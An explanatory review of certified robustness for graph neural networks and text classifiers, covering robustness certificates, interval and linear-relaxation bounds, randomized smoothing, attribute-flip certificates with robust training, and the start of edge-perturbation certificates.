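# Certified robustness for graph neural networks and text models

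## What a robustness certificate proves, and why graphs and text differ from images

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed number of classes, such as a topic for a scientific article or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Neural networks do this accurately on ordinary inputs, but researchers have known since 2013 that a small, deliberately chosen change can often switch a network's answer to a wrong class. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set can switch the answer. Researchers first developed these proofs for images, where an attacker slightly changes the brightness of many pixels. Attackers make different kinds of changes to graphs and text. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) gives the example of a fake-news detector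 on a social network, which people can try to evade by adding or removing links between accounts or by rewriting the news text.

### Margins, perturbation sets and certificates

A typical classifier computes a score for every class and returns the class with the highest. Suppose an article scores 4.1 for "neural networks", 2.6 for "genetic algorithms" and less for every other topic. The margin over the closest rival is 1.5, and the prediction holds while the margins over all rivals stay above zero. Whether an attacker can push one of them below zero depends on the perturbation set, which contains every altered input within the attacker's assumed reach. Let x be the original input, B(x) its perturbation set and f_y the score of class y. The worst-case margin of the predicted class c over a rival y is

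m(y) = the minimum, over all x̃ in B(x), of f_c(x̃) − f_y(x̃).

If m(y) is positive for every rival, no input in B(x) receives a different class.

A certificate is a procedure that either approves the prediction for an input or does not. It is sound if it never approves a prediction that some member of B(x) would change. It is complete, or exact, if it also approves every prediction that no member would change. A certificate must be sound to count as a proof. Completeness takes a lot of computation. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 internal values, and that networks of that size needed special training that limited what they could learn.

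Most certificates are therefore sound but incomplete. If a prediction is not certified, either an adversarial example exists or the proof was too weak to rule one out. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, reduced this ambiguity by also constructing an adversarial example wherever they could. They certified some predictions, showed that others were vulnerable, and left at most 30% undecided at any budget they tried.

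A certificate proves that a prediction will not change within a given perturbation budget, but the prediction may still be wrong. A classifier that labels every review "positive" is perfectly robust but useless. Researchers therefore report both the certified ratio, which is the share of predictions certified at a given budget, and the certified accuracy, which counts only the certified predictions that are also correct.

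In practice, according to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), the defender runs the certificate on each incoming input, relies on the certified predictions and abstains on the rest. The incoming input may already contain the attacker's changes, so the set that the proof covers has to include the clean original. For pixel shifts it does so automatically, because any allowed shift can also be made in reverse. But if the attacker inserts words, the defender needs a certificate that covers deletions.

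### Why tests against known attacks fell short

The usual alternative to a proof is to run known attacks against a model and count the predictions that remain correct. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show that this can miss errors. They attacked a seemingly robust digit classifier with projected gradient descent, the standard attack, which repeatedly changes the pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the error. The network still classified an image of an eight correctly after 200 steps with ten random restarts, but an exhaustive search within the same limits found a version that it classified as a two.

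In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine image defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven appeared robust because they disturbed the gradient that attacks use to find adversarial examples, but those examples still existed. Some of these defences, for example, cleaned the image with a step that has no usable derivative. The researchers ran that step as usual but computed the gradient as if it left the image unchanged. Using this and similar techniques, they broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially. They point out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, whereas an attacker needs only one success.

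Research on graphs went through the same episode a few years later. An attacker can alter the input to a trained model, which is called an evasion attack, or alter the data before training, which is called a poisoning attack. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven for close study, usually the most cited in each category, before running any experiment. Almost all the original evaluations had used non-adaptive attacks, which compute harmful edges against an undefended network and then apply them to the defended one. Mujkanovic and colleagues wrote a separate attack for each defence, with full knowledge of the model and its defences.

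One of the seven, SVD-GCN, replaces the table of edges with a low-rank approximation that keeps only its dominant patterns. It is based on the observation that the edges inserted by one well-known attack mostly disappear in such an approximation. The new attack estimates how much of each candidate edge would survive and uses its limited number of edge changes on those that would. On Cora-ML, a small citation graph of machine-learning articles, changing 2% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 24%. Developing a first working attack on SVD-GCN took about three days of work, compared with half an hour for another defence, which deletes edges between dissimilar articles.

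Across all seven defences, a summary measure of robustness across budgets fell by 40% on average, and almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended network under the strongest attacks on the whole test set. Mujkanovic and colleagues first tuned each defence to make it as strong as they could, so careless reimplementation does not explain these results. The evidence comes mostly from two small citation graphs, which limits it. It also assumes an attacker who knows everything, which they consider unlikely outside the laboratory, but this is the right test for these defences because they were claimed to be robust in the worst case.

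Better attacks cannot guarantee robustness, because a successful attack only shows an upper bound on how many changes a prediction tolerates. If an attack succeeds with nine changes and a certificate covers five, the prediction tolerates between five and eight. A better attack could lower the upper bound, but not the certified lower bound. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the continual risk of more sophisticated attacks as the reason for certification.

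### Bounding a small network

Many image networks alternate two operations. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants; a ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero, so that z becomes max(0, z). Consider a network with a single input x, whose original value is 0 and which an attacker may move anywhere between −1 and 1. Two hidden units compute h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5), and the margin over the only rival class is

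m = 0.9 − h₁ + 2h₂.

The margin is 0.9 at x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 0.4 at x = 0.5. Because the minimum is positive, the prediction is robust. Drawing the curve is enough to check this for one input, but thousands of inputs require a bound.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, layer by layer. Gowal and colleagues describe each interval by its centre μ and half-width r. A linear layer with weights W and constants b maps the centre to Wμ + b and the half-width to |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is applied to both end points. In the example, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The input of the second unit lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5. The lowest margin compatible with these limits is 0.9 − 1 + 0 = −0.1, so the certificate fails. The bound is too pessimistic because it combines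 h₁ = 1, which requires x = 1, with h₂ = 0, which requires x to be at most 0.5.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, retain the link between the units. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u. They replace the bent line h = max(0, z) with the smallest convex region around it, a triangle with the sides

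h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is a straight line over the whole range and needs no approximation. All the conditions are linear, so finding the lowest margin becomes a linear program, which can be solved efficiently. The triangle contains every value that the real unit can take, so the computed minimum is never higher than the true one, and a positive result still proves robustness. In the example, the third condition is h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2. The minimum is again at x = 0.5 and equals 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15, which certifies the prediction.

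Replacing 0.9 with 0.6 in the formula for m makes the same calculation give −0.15, although the true minimum is 0.1. The method is incomplete because it cannot show that this prediction is robust, even though it is.

Tighter bounds do not always give better results in practice, because one can train a network to suit a looser bound. Gowal and colleagues add a second term to the ordinary training loss, computed from the worst scores that the intervals allow: the lower limit for the true class and the upper limits for all others. They start with intervals of width zero and widen them gradually, since training is unstable otherwise. On handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, they reduced the provable error from a previous best of 19.32% to 8.05%. Computing the bound takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

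### Smoothing with Gaussian noise

Randomized smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's interior. In the version of Cohen and colleagues, one adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the network (the base classifier) on many noisy copies, and returns the most frequent class. This majority vote is the smoothed classifier. If the winning class has probability p, greater than one half, then no shift of the input shorter than

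R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the vote. The length is the ordinary Euclidean one, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the certified radius about 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the input, and an attacker who shifts the input shifts the whole cloud by the same distance. We know only that the base classifier assigns the winning class to 90% of the original cloud. The least favourable classifier consistent with this has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, 0.64 away from the input. Against that classifier, a shift of 0.3 leaves about 75% of the copies on the winning class's side, and a shift of 0.64 leaves exactly half. Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well. Because the base classifier could be the least favourable one, nobody can prove a larger radius from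 p alone.

The argument works for a network of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues used it to certify 49% accuracy at radius 0.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs on which no other kind of certificate had been feasible. A shift of length 1 can change a single pixel by the full brightness range of 255 steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each. More noise allows a larger radius but lowers accuracy. For radius 3, the best setting was σ = 1, with a certified accuracy of 12% and an ordinary accuracy of 44%.

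Researchers estimate p from samples because they cannot compute it exactly for a neural network, so the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence instead of certainty. Zargarbashi and colleagues give 2,000 runs of the model per input as a typical number. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if the model assigns the same class to all 2,000 samples, the 99.9% confidence lower bound on p is only about 0.9965, which gives a radius of 1.35 for σ = 0.5.

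### How graphs and texts enter a network

The standard task on graphs is node classification, which means predicting the classes of most nodes in a graph from the known classes of a few. In the version of Cora-ML that Zügner and Günnemann use, the nodes are 2,995 articles with 8,416 links and seven topics. Each article has 2,879 binary attributes that record which words it contains.

A graph neural network (GNN) computes each node's output from the node's own data and that of its neighbours. In the graph convolutional network (GCN), the simplest common kind, one layer turns a table H, with one row of numbers for each node, into

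H′ = ReLU(Â H W), with Â = D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2).

W holds the trained weights. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and 0 elsewhere, and adding the identity matrix I links each node to itself. The diagonal matrix D holds each node's number of links, including the link to itself. Multiplying by Â forms a weighted sum over each node and its neighbours, in which the link between u and v has weight 1/√(d_u d_v). For example, if three nodes are connected in a row, the middle one has d = 3 and the outer ones have d = 2, so the middle node's sum includes its own row with weight 0.33 and each neighbour's row with weight 0.41. If an attacker links the middle node to a fourth, previously isolated node, these weights drop to 0.25 and 0.35. The new edge therefore adds the fourth node's data to the sum and reduces the weight of every row already in it.

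In a two-layer graph neural network, a node's output depends on all nodes within two steps. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the transductive setting, where the nodes to classify are already in the graph during training, from the inductive setting, where they arrive later. Poisoning matters most in the transductive setting, where one change to the graph affects both training and prediction.

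A text model first looks up each word, or fragment of a word, in a table of vectors. Each vector, called an embedding, is a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers learned in training, and words with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings. A review of 20 words enters the network as 20 vectors. From then on the network computes with continuous numbers, much as an image network does, so image methods look easier to transfer to text than they are.

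### What discreteness changes

An image certificate may cover all changes of at most 0.1 per pixel. An edge or attribute in a graph is either 0 or 1, so the smallest possible change has size 1. A ball of radius 0.1 around a graph contains no other graph, so a proof for that ball is correct but useless. Similarly, a small ball around a word's embedding contains no other word, and a ball large enough to reach its synonyms consists almost entirely of points that correspond to no word. Certificates for discrete data therefore count changes. Zügner and Günnemann limit the number of attribute flips both across a node's whole neighbourhood (the global budget) and at any single node (the local budget). Certificates for word replacements commonly use a fixed list of permitted synonyms for each word.

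Limiting the number of discrete changes makes the set of possible inputs finite, but it is still far too large to search. There are about 10^33 ways to flip twelve of the 2,879 attributes of one Cora-ML article. A 20-word text with eight alternatives for each word has 9^20 versions, or roughly 1.2 × 10^19, and checking them all at a billion per second would take 385 years.

Gradients, which guide most attacks on images, are less dependable for graphs and text. They indicate how the score would respond to a slightly stronger edge or a slightly shifted word vector, but an edge is either present or absent, and the shifted vector matches no actual word. Attackers on graphs often let each entry of the adjacency matrix vary between 0 and 1, follow the gradient, treat the resulting values as probabilities and sample real edges from them. Mujkanovic and colleagues list the gap between the fractional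 solution and the real graphs as one of the main weaknesses of this approach. A defender can also allow fractional edges, with less risk, because a lower bound on the score over all fractional graphs also holds for the real ones, though it may be too low to be useful.

Real graphs also have few of their possible edges, so random flips at a single rate, the obvious equivalent of Gaussian noise, work poorly. Bojchevski and colleagues calculate that flipping each entry of Cora-ML's adjacency matrix with a probability of only 1% would add about 79,000 spurious entries. That is about 28 new neighbours per node, in a graph whose nodes have six on average. This much noise obscures the graph's structure and makes the vote less accurate. Lower flip probabilities preserve the structure but yield smaller radii, so Bojchevski and colleagues flip existing and absent edges at different rates.

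A certificate cannot treat a node as a separate input, as it does an image. An attacker can leave the target node untouched and alter the attributes of a neighbour's neighbour, so the proof has to cover the whole neighbourhood. The same alteration can also affect the predictions of every other node nearby.

Robustness is harder to define for text and graphs than for images. A faint change to a photograph does not change its subject, so any change of prediction is an error. Replacing one word can turn "a good film" into "a bad film", and then the prediction should change. On a graph, people cannot tell by inspection whether a change has altered a node's true class. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, therefore generated artificial graphs from a known random process, in which a node's class determines the distribution of its features and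 the probability of its links. This let them compute a node's most probable class before and after an attack. For a majority of nodes, the usual perturbation sets contained a large fraction of graphs in which that class had changed. The researchers relate this to the small number of neighbours that most nodes have, since an attacker who can change a few edges can cut such a node off from its surroundings.

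Every GNN they examined kept its original prediction on some of these graphs, a fault they call over-robustness. They observed similar patterns on real data, but no known process determines the true class there after a change, so the exact extent of the problem is uncertain. Under a certificate over such a set, the fault would count as a success. Tolerating five altered edges is good for a node with fifty neighbours but quite possibly a defect for a node with two.

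## Altered node attributes: the first certificate for graph convolutional networks

Zügner and Günnemann published the first robustness certificate for graph neural networks in 2019. It covers changes to binary node attributes, such as the words recorded for each article in a citation graph, and assumes the edges are fixed. They adapted the linear relaxation of Wong and Kolter to attributes that can only be 0 or 1, and to attackers who can affect a node's classification by changing its neighbours' attributes. The resulting bound is fast enough to compute during training, and training with it more than quadrupled the share of certified nodes on two of the three graphs they tested.

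### The neighbourhood and the two budgets

In a two-layer GCN with one hidden layer, the class scores of a target node t depend only on the attributes of nodes within two steps of t, so Zügner and Günnemann cut the matrices down to this neighbourhood. The first layer uses these attributes to compute hidden rows for t and its direct neighbours. The second layer computes only the row of scores for t. These scores are the same as in the full graph because the remaining entries of Â keep their original weights.

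The perturbation set contains every binary table X̃ that differs from the original X in at most Q entries overall (the global budget) and at most q entries per row (the local budget). Flips are reversible, like pixel shifts, so the set around an altered table also contains the original.

In the experiments, q is 1% of the number of attributes, or 28 words per article on Cora-ML, 37 on Citeseer and 5 on PubMed. The main results are for Q = 12. At that budget, the per-node limit restricts the attacker only on PubMed. On the other two graphs, the attacker can make all twelve flips in one article, including the target.

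### The worst flips in a linear network

Without ReLUs, a GCN's margin is a weighted sum of the attributes, so each flip changes the margin by a fixed amount, whatever the other flips are. This amount is the product of the node's weight in the target's sum and the word's weight in favour of the predicted class over the rival. An attacker ignores flips that raise the margin. The damage of any other flip is the amount by which it lowers the margin.

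Suppose the clean margin is 1.0 and the attacker can reach two nodes. The possible damages are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 at node A, and 0.3 and 0.2 at node B. With q = 1 and Q = 2, the worst attack takes 0.5 from A and 0.3 from B, which leaves a margin of 0.2. With q = 2 and Q = 2, the attacker can make both flips at A, which does 0.9 damage and leaves a margin of 0.1. Raising Q to 3 adds the 0.3 at B, and the margin falls to −0.2. In each case, the worst attack consists of the Q largest damages among the q largest at each node, so one can find it by sorting instead of searching over all combinations.

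Linear programs need continuous variables, so Zügner and Günnemann let each attribute take any value between 0 and 1 and limit the total amount of change instead of the number of flips. In the linear network, this relaxation gives the attacker no advantage. With q = 2 and Q = 2, for example, half-flipping the four largest entries uses the whole budget and causes 0.7 damage, compared with 0.9 for two whole flips at A. Moving budget from a less damaging flip to a more damaging one never weakens the attack, so at least one of the best attacks uses only whole flips.

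### Replacing each ReLU with a line

The certificate replaces each ReLU with the triangle described earlier. Solving the resulting linear program for every node and every rival class would be slow, so Wong and Kolter use its dual, a maximisation problem in which any admissible point gives a value no higher than the linear program's minimum. If one admissible point gives a positive value, the minimum is positive too, and the prediction is robust.

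The small network from the previous section shows what a point of the dual is. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and its margin is m = 0.9 − h₁ + 2h₂, with h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5). A high h₁ lowers the margin, so the bound uses the upper edge of its triangle, h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2. A low h₂ lowers the margin, so the bound needs a line that stays below this ReLU. Every line Ω(x − 0.5) with a slope Ω between 0 and 1 does. Therefore

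m ≥ 0.9 − (x + 1)/2 + 2Ω(x − 0.5).

With Ω = 0 the right-hand side can fall to −0.1, and with Ω = 1 to −2.1. With Ω = 0.25 the terms in x cancel, and the bound is 0.15 for every x, the same minimum that the linear program gave. Even a badly chosen slope gives a correct bound, but of these three only the bound of 0.15 is precise enough to certify the prediction.

Wong and Kolter therefore skip the optimisation and set Ω = u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper edge. For h₂ this is 0.5/2 = 0.25, which happens to be the best value.

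On a graph, the calculation runs backwards from the margin to the attributes, much as in backpropagation. It starts with a coefficient of 1 for the predicted class and −1 for the rival. At each layer it multiplies the coefficients by the weights and by the transpose of Â, which spreads each node's coefficients over its neighbours, and it replaces each ReLU with the appropriate line. The result is a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the attributes. Each possible flip then changes the bound by a fixed amount, as in the linear network, and sorting the flips by this amount finds the worst ones.

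The dual has a multiplier ρ for the global budget and a multiplier η for each node's own budget. Zügner and Günnemann proved that for any fixed slopes Ω, the best values of these multipliers follow directly from the sorted list, so only Ω remains to be chosen. The multiplier ρ is the Q-th largest damage on the list of each node's q largest. A node's η is the amount by which its smallest listed damage exceeds ρ, or zero if it does not. In the example with q = 1 and Q = 2, the list contains 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, so ρ = 0.3, η is 0.2 for A and η is 0 for B. Multiplying each budget by its multiplier and adding the results gives 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, which is exactly the damage of the worst attack.

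Zügner and Günnemann also conclude that the relaxed linear program as a whole always has a binary optimum, so allowing fractional attributes does not loosen the bound. Their argument works for fixed slopes but not for the whole program. For example, a network with one attribute x, currently 0, can have the margin 1 − x + 2 max(0, 2x − 1). The margin is 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, but the linear program finds a minimum of 0.5 at x = 0.5. If the constant were 0.4 instead of 1, the prediction would be robust, but the program would return −0.1 and fail to certify it. The certificates remain valid, but the relaxation is sometimes looser than their theorem implies.

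### Limits for the hidden units

The lines depend on the limits l and u of each hidden unit's input. In the first layer this input is a weighted sum of attributes, so the same sorting gives exact limits for binary flips. *Abstract Interpretation Based Robustness Certification for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this step with a budget of one flip. In its example, a unit's input is 0.1. The flip that lowers it most subtracts 0.6 and the flip that raises it most adds 0.2, so the limits are −0.5 and 0.3.

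A GCN with one hidden layer needs only these limits. For deeper networks, Zügner and Günnemann pass the intervals from layer to layer, which is less precise. Even exact limits leave some slack, because each one assumes that the attacker uses the whole budget on a single unit, and no single attack can drive all the units to their limits at once.

The time to compute the first-layer limits for all nodes grows with the size of the attribute table and with the number of edges times q. With the default slopes, bounding a node's margins then takes roughly as long as running the cut-down network once per class.

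### Proving that a prediction is not robust

Sorting also identifies the flips that damage the bound most while staying within both budgets. Zügner and Günnemann apply these flips to the graph and run the original network, with its real ReLUs, on the result. If a margin is negative, the altered graph is an adversarial example, which proves that the prediction is not robust. In the linear example with q = 2 and Q = 3, the attack consists of the flips with damages 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the real margin is −0.2.

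For a network with ReLUs, the selected flips may not be the worst ones, so the attack can fail even when another attack would succeed. A node stays undecided if its lower bound is not positive and the constructed attack does not change its class.

### How robust ordinary networks were

The experiments used GCNs with one hidden layer of 32 units. The datasets included Cora-ML, Citeseer (3,312 nodes, 4,715 edges, 3,703 attributes and six classes) and PubMed (19,717 nodes, 44,324 edges, 500 attributes and three classes). A tenth of the nodes had labels for training. The reported figures for training are averages over five random choices of these nodes.

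Ordinary training produced fragile networks. At Q = 12, Zügner and Günnemann certified 54% of nodes on Cora-ML and 17% on Citeseer. They found successful attacks on about a quarter of the nodes on Cora-ML and two thirds on Citeseer. The remaining nodes, roughly a fifth on Cora-ML and a sixth on Citeseer, were undecided. Labelled nodes were more robust on average than unlabelled ones.

They also compared the default slopes with optimised ones. With optimised slopes, the lower bound equalled the margin under the constructed attack for most nodes, so it was exact for those nodes. The default slopes reduced the largest certified Q, averaged over nodes, by 0.54 on Cora-ML, 0.18 on Citeseer and 2.3 on PubMed. Zügner and Günnemann call the difference negligible and use the default slopes in all further experiments. This seems fair for Cora-ML and Citeseer, but a loss of 2.3 is considerable on PubMed,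 where the average under ordinary training was only 5.82.

Some nodes withstood far more changes than others. Zügner and Günnemann relate this to neighbourhood purity, the share of nodes within two steps of the target that the network assigns to the same class as the target. On Cora-ML, almost all nodes that they could certify for 50 or more flips had a purity of at least 80%. This is probably because the words of same-class neighbours favour that class, so an attacker has to outweigh more evidence.

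Nodes with a medium number of neighbours tended to be the most robust. When a node has few neighbours, each one has a large weight, and when it has many, the attacker has more places to make changes. These are correlations on citation graphs, where linked articles usually share a topic. On a graph whose links mostly join different classes, few nodes would have pure neighbourhoods.

### Training with the bound

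The lower bound is differentiable, so one can train a network to increase it. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Wong and Kolter made this loss robust for images by computing it from the worst-case margins instead of the actual scores. For a node with correct class y and lower bounds m(k) on its margins over the rivals k, the robust cross-entropy is

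log(1 + Σₖ exp(−m(k))).

This loss falls as the worst-case margins grow but never reaches zero. With a single rival class, it is about 0.105 at a margin of 2.2 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by enlarging margins that are already positive, so the network ends up giving probabilities close to 1 even under the worst attack, including in cases where it should be unsure.

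Zügner and Günnemann proposed a robust hinge loss that stops at a chosen margin M:

Σₖ max(0, M − m(k)).

If M is 2.2 and the lower bounds for two rival classes are 2.5 and 0.4, the first adds nothing to the loss and the second adds 1.8. Once every bound reaches M, the loss is zero and the node is certified with a margin of at least M. Training minimizes the sum of this loss and the ordinary cross-entropy of the original network. The cross-entropy trains the network to classify, and the relaxed network is used only to enforce robustness. Once all training nodes reach the margin, only the cross-entropy still contributes to the loss.

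Robustness at the labelled nodes does not guarantee robustness elsewhere, and 90% of the nodes have no label. The hinge loss can also use the unlabelled nodes, since they are in the training graph. Zügner and Günnemann treat the network's current prediction for an unlabelled node as its class and require a positive worst-case margin over the other classes. The required margin is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, for labelled nodes, but only log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, for unlabelled ones, because the predictions may be wrong. With two classes, these margins correspond to worst-case probabilities of 90% and 60%. With more classes, the guaranteed probabilities are lower because several other classes can share the remaining probability.

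The robust cross-entropy does not extend to unlabelled nodes in this way. If the network gives a node a 99% probability for some class, training would push it towards the same certainty under the worst attack, even if the class is wrong. If the prediction is uncertain, training would tend to preserve that uncertainty even where the network could do better. The hinge loss only requires the predicted class to keep a modest lead.

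Training first uses only the labelled nodes until the loss stops improving, and then uses all nodes. Each training step draws 20 nodes, extracts their two-hop neighbourhoods and recomputes the bounds on the hidden units, which takes most of the time.

Zügner and Günnemann trained for Q = 12 and obtained the following results.

| Graph | Training loss | Certified at Q = 12 | Average largest certified Q | Accuracy, labelled nodes | Accuracy, unlabelled nodes |
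|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | Cross-entropy | 17% | 6.77 | 100% | 67% |
| Citeseer | Robust cross-entropy | 58% | 18.62 | 99% | 69% |
| Citeseer | Robust hinge, labelled nodes | 54% | 15.51 | 99% | 68% |
| Citeseer | Robust hinge, all nodes | 76% | 18.48 | 99% | 68% |
| Cora-ML | Cross-entropy | 54% | 16.36 | 100% | 83% |
| Cora-ML | Robust cross-entropy | 77% | 38.58 | 100% | 83% |
| Cora-ML | Robust hinge, labelled nodes | 74% | 32.49 | 100% | 83% |
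| Cora-ML | Robust hinge, all nodes | 91% | 35.58 | 100% | 83% |
| PubMed | Cross-entropy | 15% | 5.82 | 99% | 86% |
| PubMed | Robust cross-entropy | 62% | 50.68 | 88% | 84% |
| PubMed | Robust hinge, labelled nodes | 62% | 48.56 | 90% | 85% |
| PubMed | Robust hinge, all nodes | 63% | 47.56 | 90% | 86% |

Training on all nodes with the hinge loss raised the certified share from 17% to 76% on Citeseer, from 54% to 91% on Cora-ML and from 15% to 63% on PubMed. Accuracy on unlabelled nodes hardly changed. Some nodes that had a known adversarial example under the ordinary network received certificates after robust training, so the training made the network more robust, not just easier to certify. On PubMed, accuracy on labelled nodes fell from 99% to 90%, close to the accuracy on unlabelled nodes, so the ordinary network may have partly memorised its training labels.

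Much of the improvement on the two smaller graphs came from the unlabelled nodes. Including them in the hinge loss added 22 percentage points on Citeseer and 17 on Cora-ML, but only one on PubMed. The robust cross-entropy reached the highest average certified Q on all three graphs, even where it certified far fewer nodes at Q = 12. This fits the concern about overconfidence, because that loss keeps strengthening nodes that are already safe while others remain below the target.

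Most of the nodes counted in these percentages were also used in training, without their labels, so the 91% on Cora-ML applies to a graph whose nodes are all known in advance. For articles added later, the 74% from robust training on labelled nodes only may be a better guide, because that training did not optimise robustness at the other nodes. Zügner and Günnemann did not test such articles.

The table also lists certified share and accuracy separately, but not certified accuracy. After hinge training on all nodes, accuracy across labelled and unlabelled nodes was about 71% on Citeseer and 85% on Cora-ML, while 76% and 91% of nodes had certificates. At least 5% of nodes on Citeseer and 6% on Cora-ML therefore had a certificate for a wrong class. Training on unlabelled nodes can contribute to this because it stabilises the current prediction whether or not it is right.

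Training for a larger budget lowered accuracy, mainly on labelled nodes. On Citeseer, raising Q from 12 to 48 lowered accuracy from 99% to 87% on labelled nodes and from 68% to 66% on the others. When three networks were trained on Cora-ML with different budgets, each was the most robust of them at its own training budget. A defender therefore has to decide in advance roughly how many changes to expect.

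Zügner and Günnemann also tracked the worst-case margins during training. Under standard training, the average margin fell, most clearly for unlabelled nodes, so the network became less robust even as it learned to classify. With the hinge loss, the average margin rose to the two chosen values.

### Faster and tighter bounds

Later methods for the same problem give up some precision for speed. Liu, Peng and colleagues dropped the dual and passed intervals forward through the whole graph at once, without cutting out a neighbourhood for each node. They start from the range of each hidden unit after the first layer, because starting from the attributes would give every attribute the interval from 0 to 1, as if the attacker could rewrite every word. A version that needs even less computation multiplies the largest effect of one flip by the budget instead of adding up the largest separate effects.

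The method was faster than the 2019 certificate on all three graphs. But its intervals leave out the links between units, so it could not certify the small network. Liu, Peng and colleagues used a single budget, so they set q and Q to the same value in their comparison.

Chen, Marussy and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying robustness of graph convolutional networks for node perturbation*, use polyhedra, which keep some of these links. They first released the method in 2024. A polyhedral method bounds each hidden value between two linear functions of the previous layer. For a ReLU whose input can have either sign, the upper function is the upper edge of the triangle, and the lower one is either 0 or the input itself. Substituting these functions backwards, layer by layer, gives a bound on the margin that is linear in the attributes.

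In terms of the dual, the polyhedra method sets each slope Ω to either 0 or 1, which can give a better lower limit on the margin than the default slope. Suppose a unit's input lies between −1 and 1 and its output adds to the margin. The unit contributes at least 0, and a slope of 0 gives exactly this limit, while the default slope of 0.5 allows a contribution of −0.5. In the small network, however, the default slope gives the better limit, 0.15 compared with −0.1 for a slope of 0. Optimising the slopes is at least as precise as either rule, provided the limits on the hidden units are the same.

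Chen and colleagues found that their method tightened both the upper and lower bounds on robustness and reduced the running time. A tighter lower bound certifies more changes, and a tighter upper bound comes from finding smaller successful attacks, so both reduce the number of undecided nodes. In the 2019 comparison of slopes, optimisation added less than one flip to the average on Cora-ML and Citeseer and 2.3 flips on PubMed, which gives an idea of how much the lower bound could improve on those networks. The speed may therefore matter more than the precision on the first two graphs. Like the dual, the polyhedra bound can also be used in training.

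An exact method would leave no nodes undecided. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, encode a network and its possible inputs as a set of constraints and have a solver search for an input that changes the prediction. If none exists, the prediction is robust. They give each attribute its own permitted range, which suits measurements such as amounts of money, but they do not limit how many attributes change, for example to twelve words out of thousands. The method therefore does not directly settle the cases that the 2019 certificate leaves open.

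*Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that research on defences has focused less on attributes than on edges, and proposes GCORN, a GCN that keeps its weight matrices close to orthonormal. Multiplying by an orthonormal matrix does not lengthen a vector, so a change in the attributes cannot grow much as it passes through the weights. The theory concerns expected robustness, which is an average over perturbations, whereas a certificate must hold for the worst one.

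The certificates for attribute flips also depend on the matrix Â being fixed. The input of every first-layer unit is then a linear function of the attributes, so sorting gives exact limits. An attacker who adds or removes an edge changes Â, including the weights of edges that remain.

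## Altered edges: exact search and its limits

When an attacker adds or removes an edge, the weights of other edges in a GCN change too. In a row of three linked articles, for example, removing one link raises the middle article's own weight from 0.33 to 0.5 and its remaining neighbour's from 0.41 to 0.5.

The method for attributes fails for altered edges for two reasons. First, each flip at a node rescales the contributions of all its other edges. The input of a first-layer unit is then no longer a sum of separate effects, so sorting the flips by damage may miss the worst combination. Second, the next layer multiplies hidden values by weights that depend on the same edges. The calculation then contains products of two unknowns, which the triangle relaxation for ReLUs does not cover.

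### A margin that is linear in PageRank

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, published the first certificate for changes to edges. They avoided the products by using a different kind of network, which they call π-PPNP. A small neural network first scores each node for every class from that node's attributes alone. The model then averages these scores over the graph, with no ReLU afterwards.

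The weights in this average come from personalised PageRank, a variant of the measure that Google used to rank web pages. Imagine a walker who starts at node t. At each step the walker follows a random outgoing edge with probability α, and otherwise jumps back to t. The personalised PageRank π_t(u) is the share of time that the walker spends at node u. These shares form the rows of the matrix

Π = (1 − α)(I − αD⁻¹A)⁻¹,

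where D now contains the number of outgoing edges of each node. Let h(u) be the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival, computed from the attributes of u alone. The margin of t is then

m(t) = Σᵤ π_t(u) h(u).

The attacker can change the PageRank values but not h, because the attributes are fixed. The margin is the average value of h that the walker encounters, so the attacker tries to steer the walker towards nodes where h is low.

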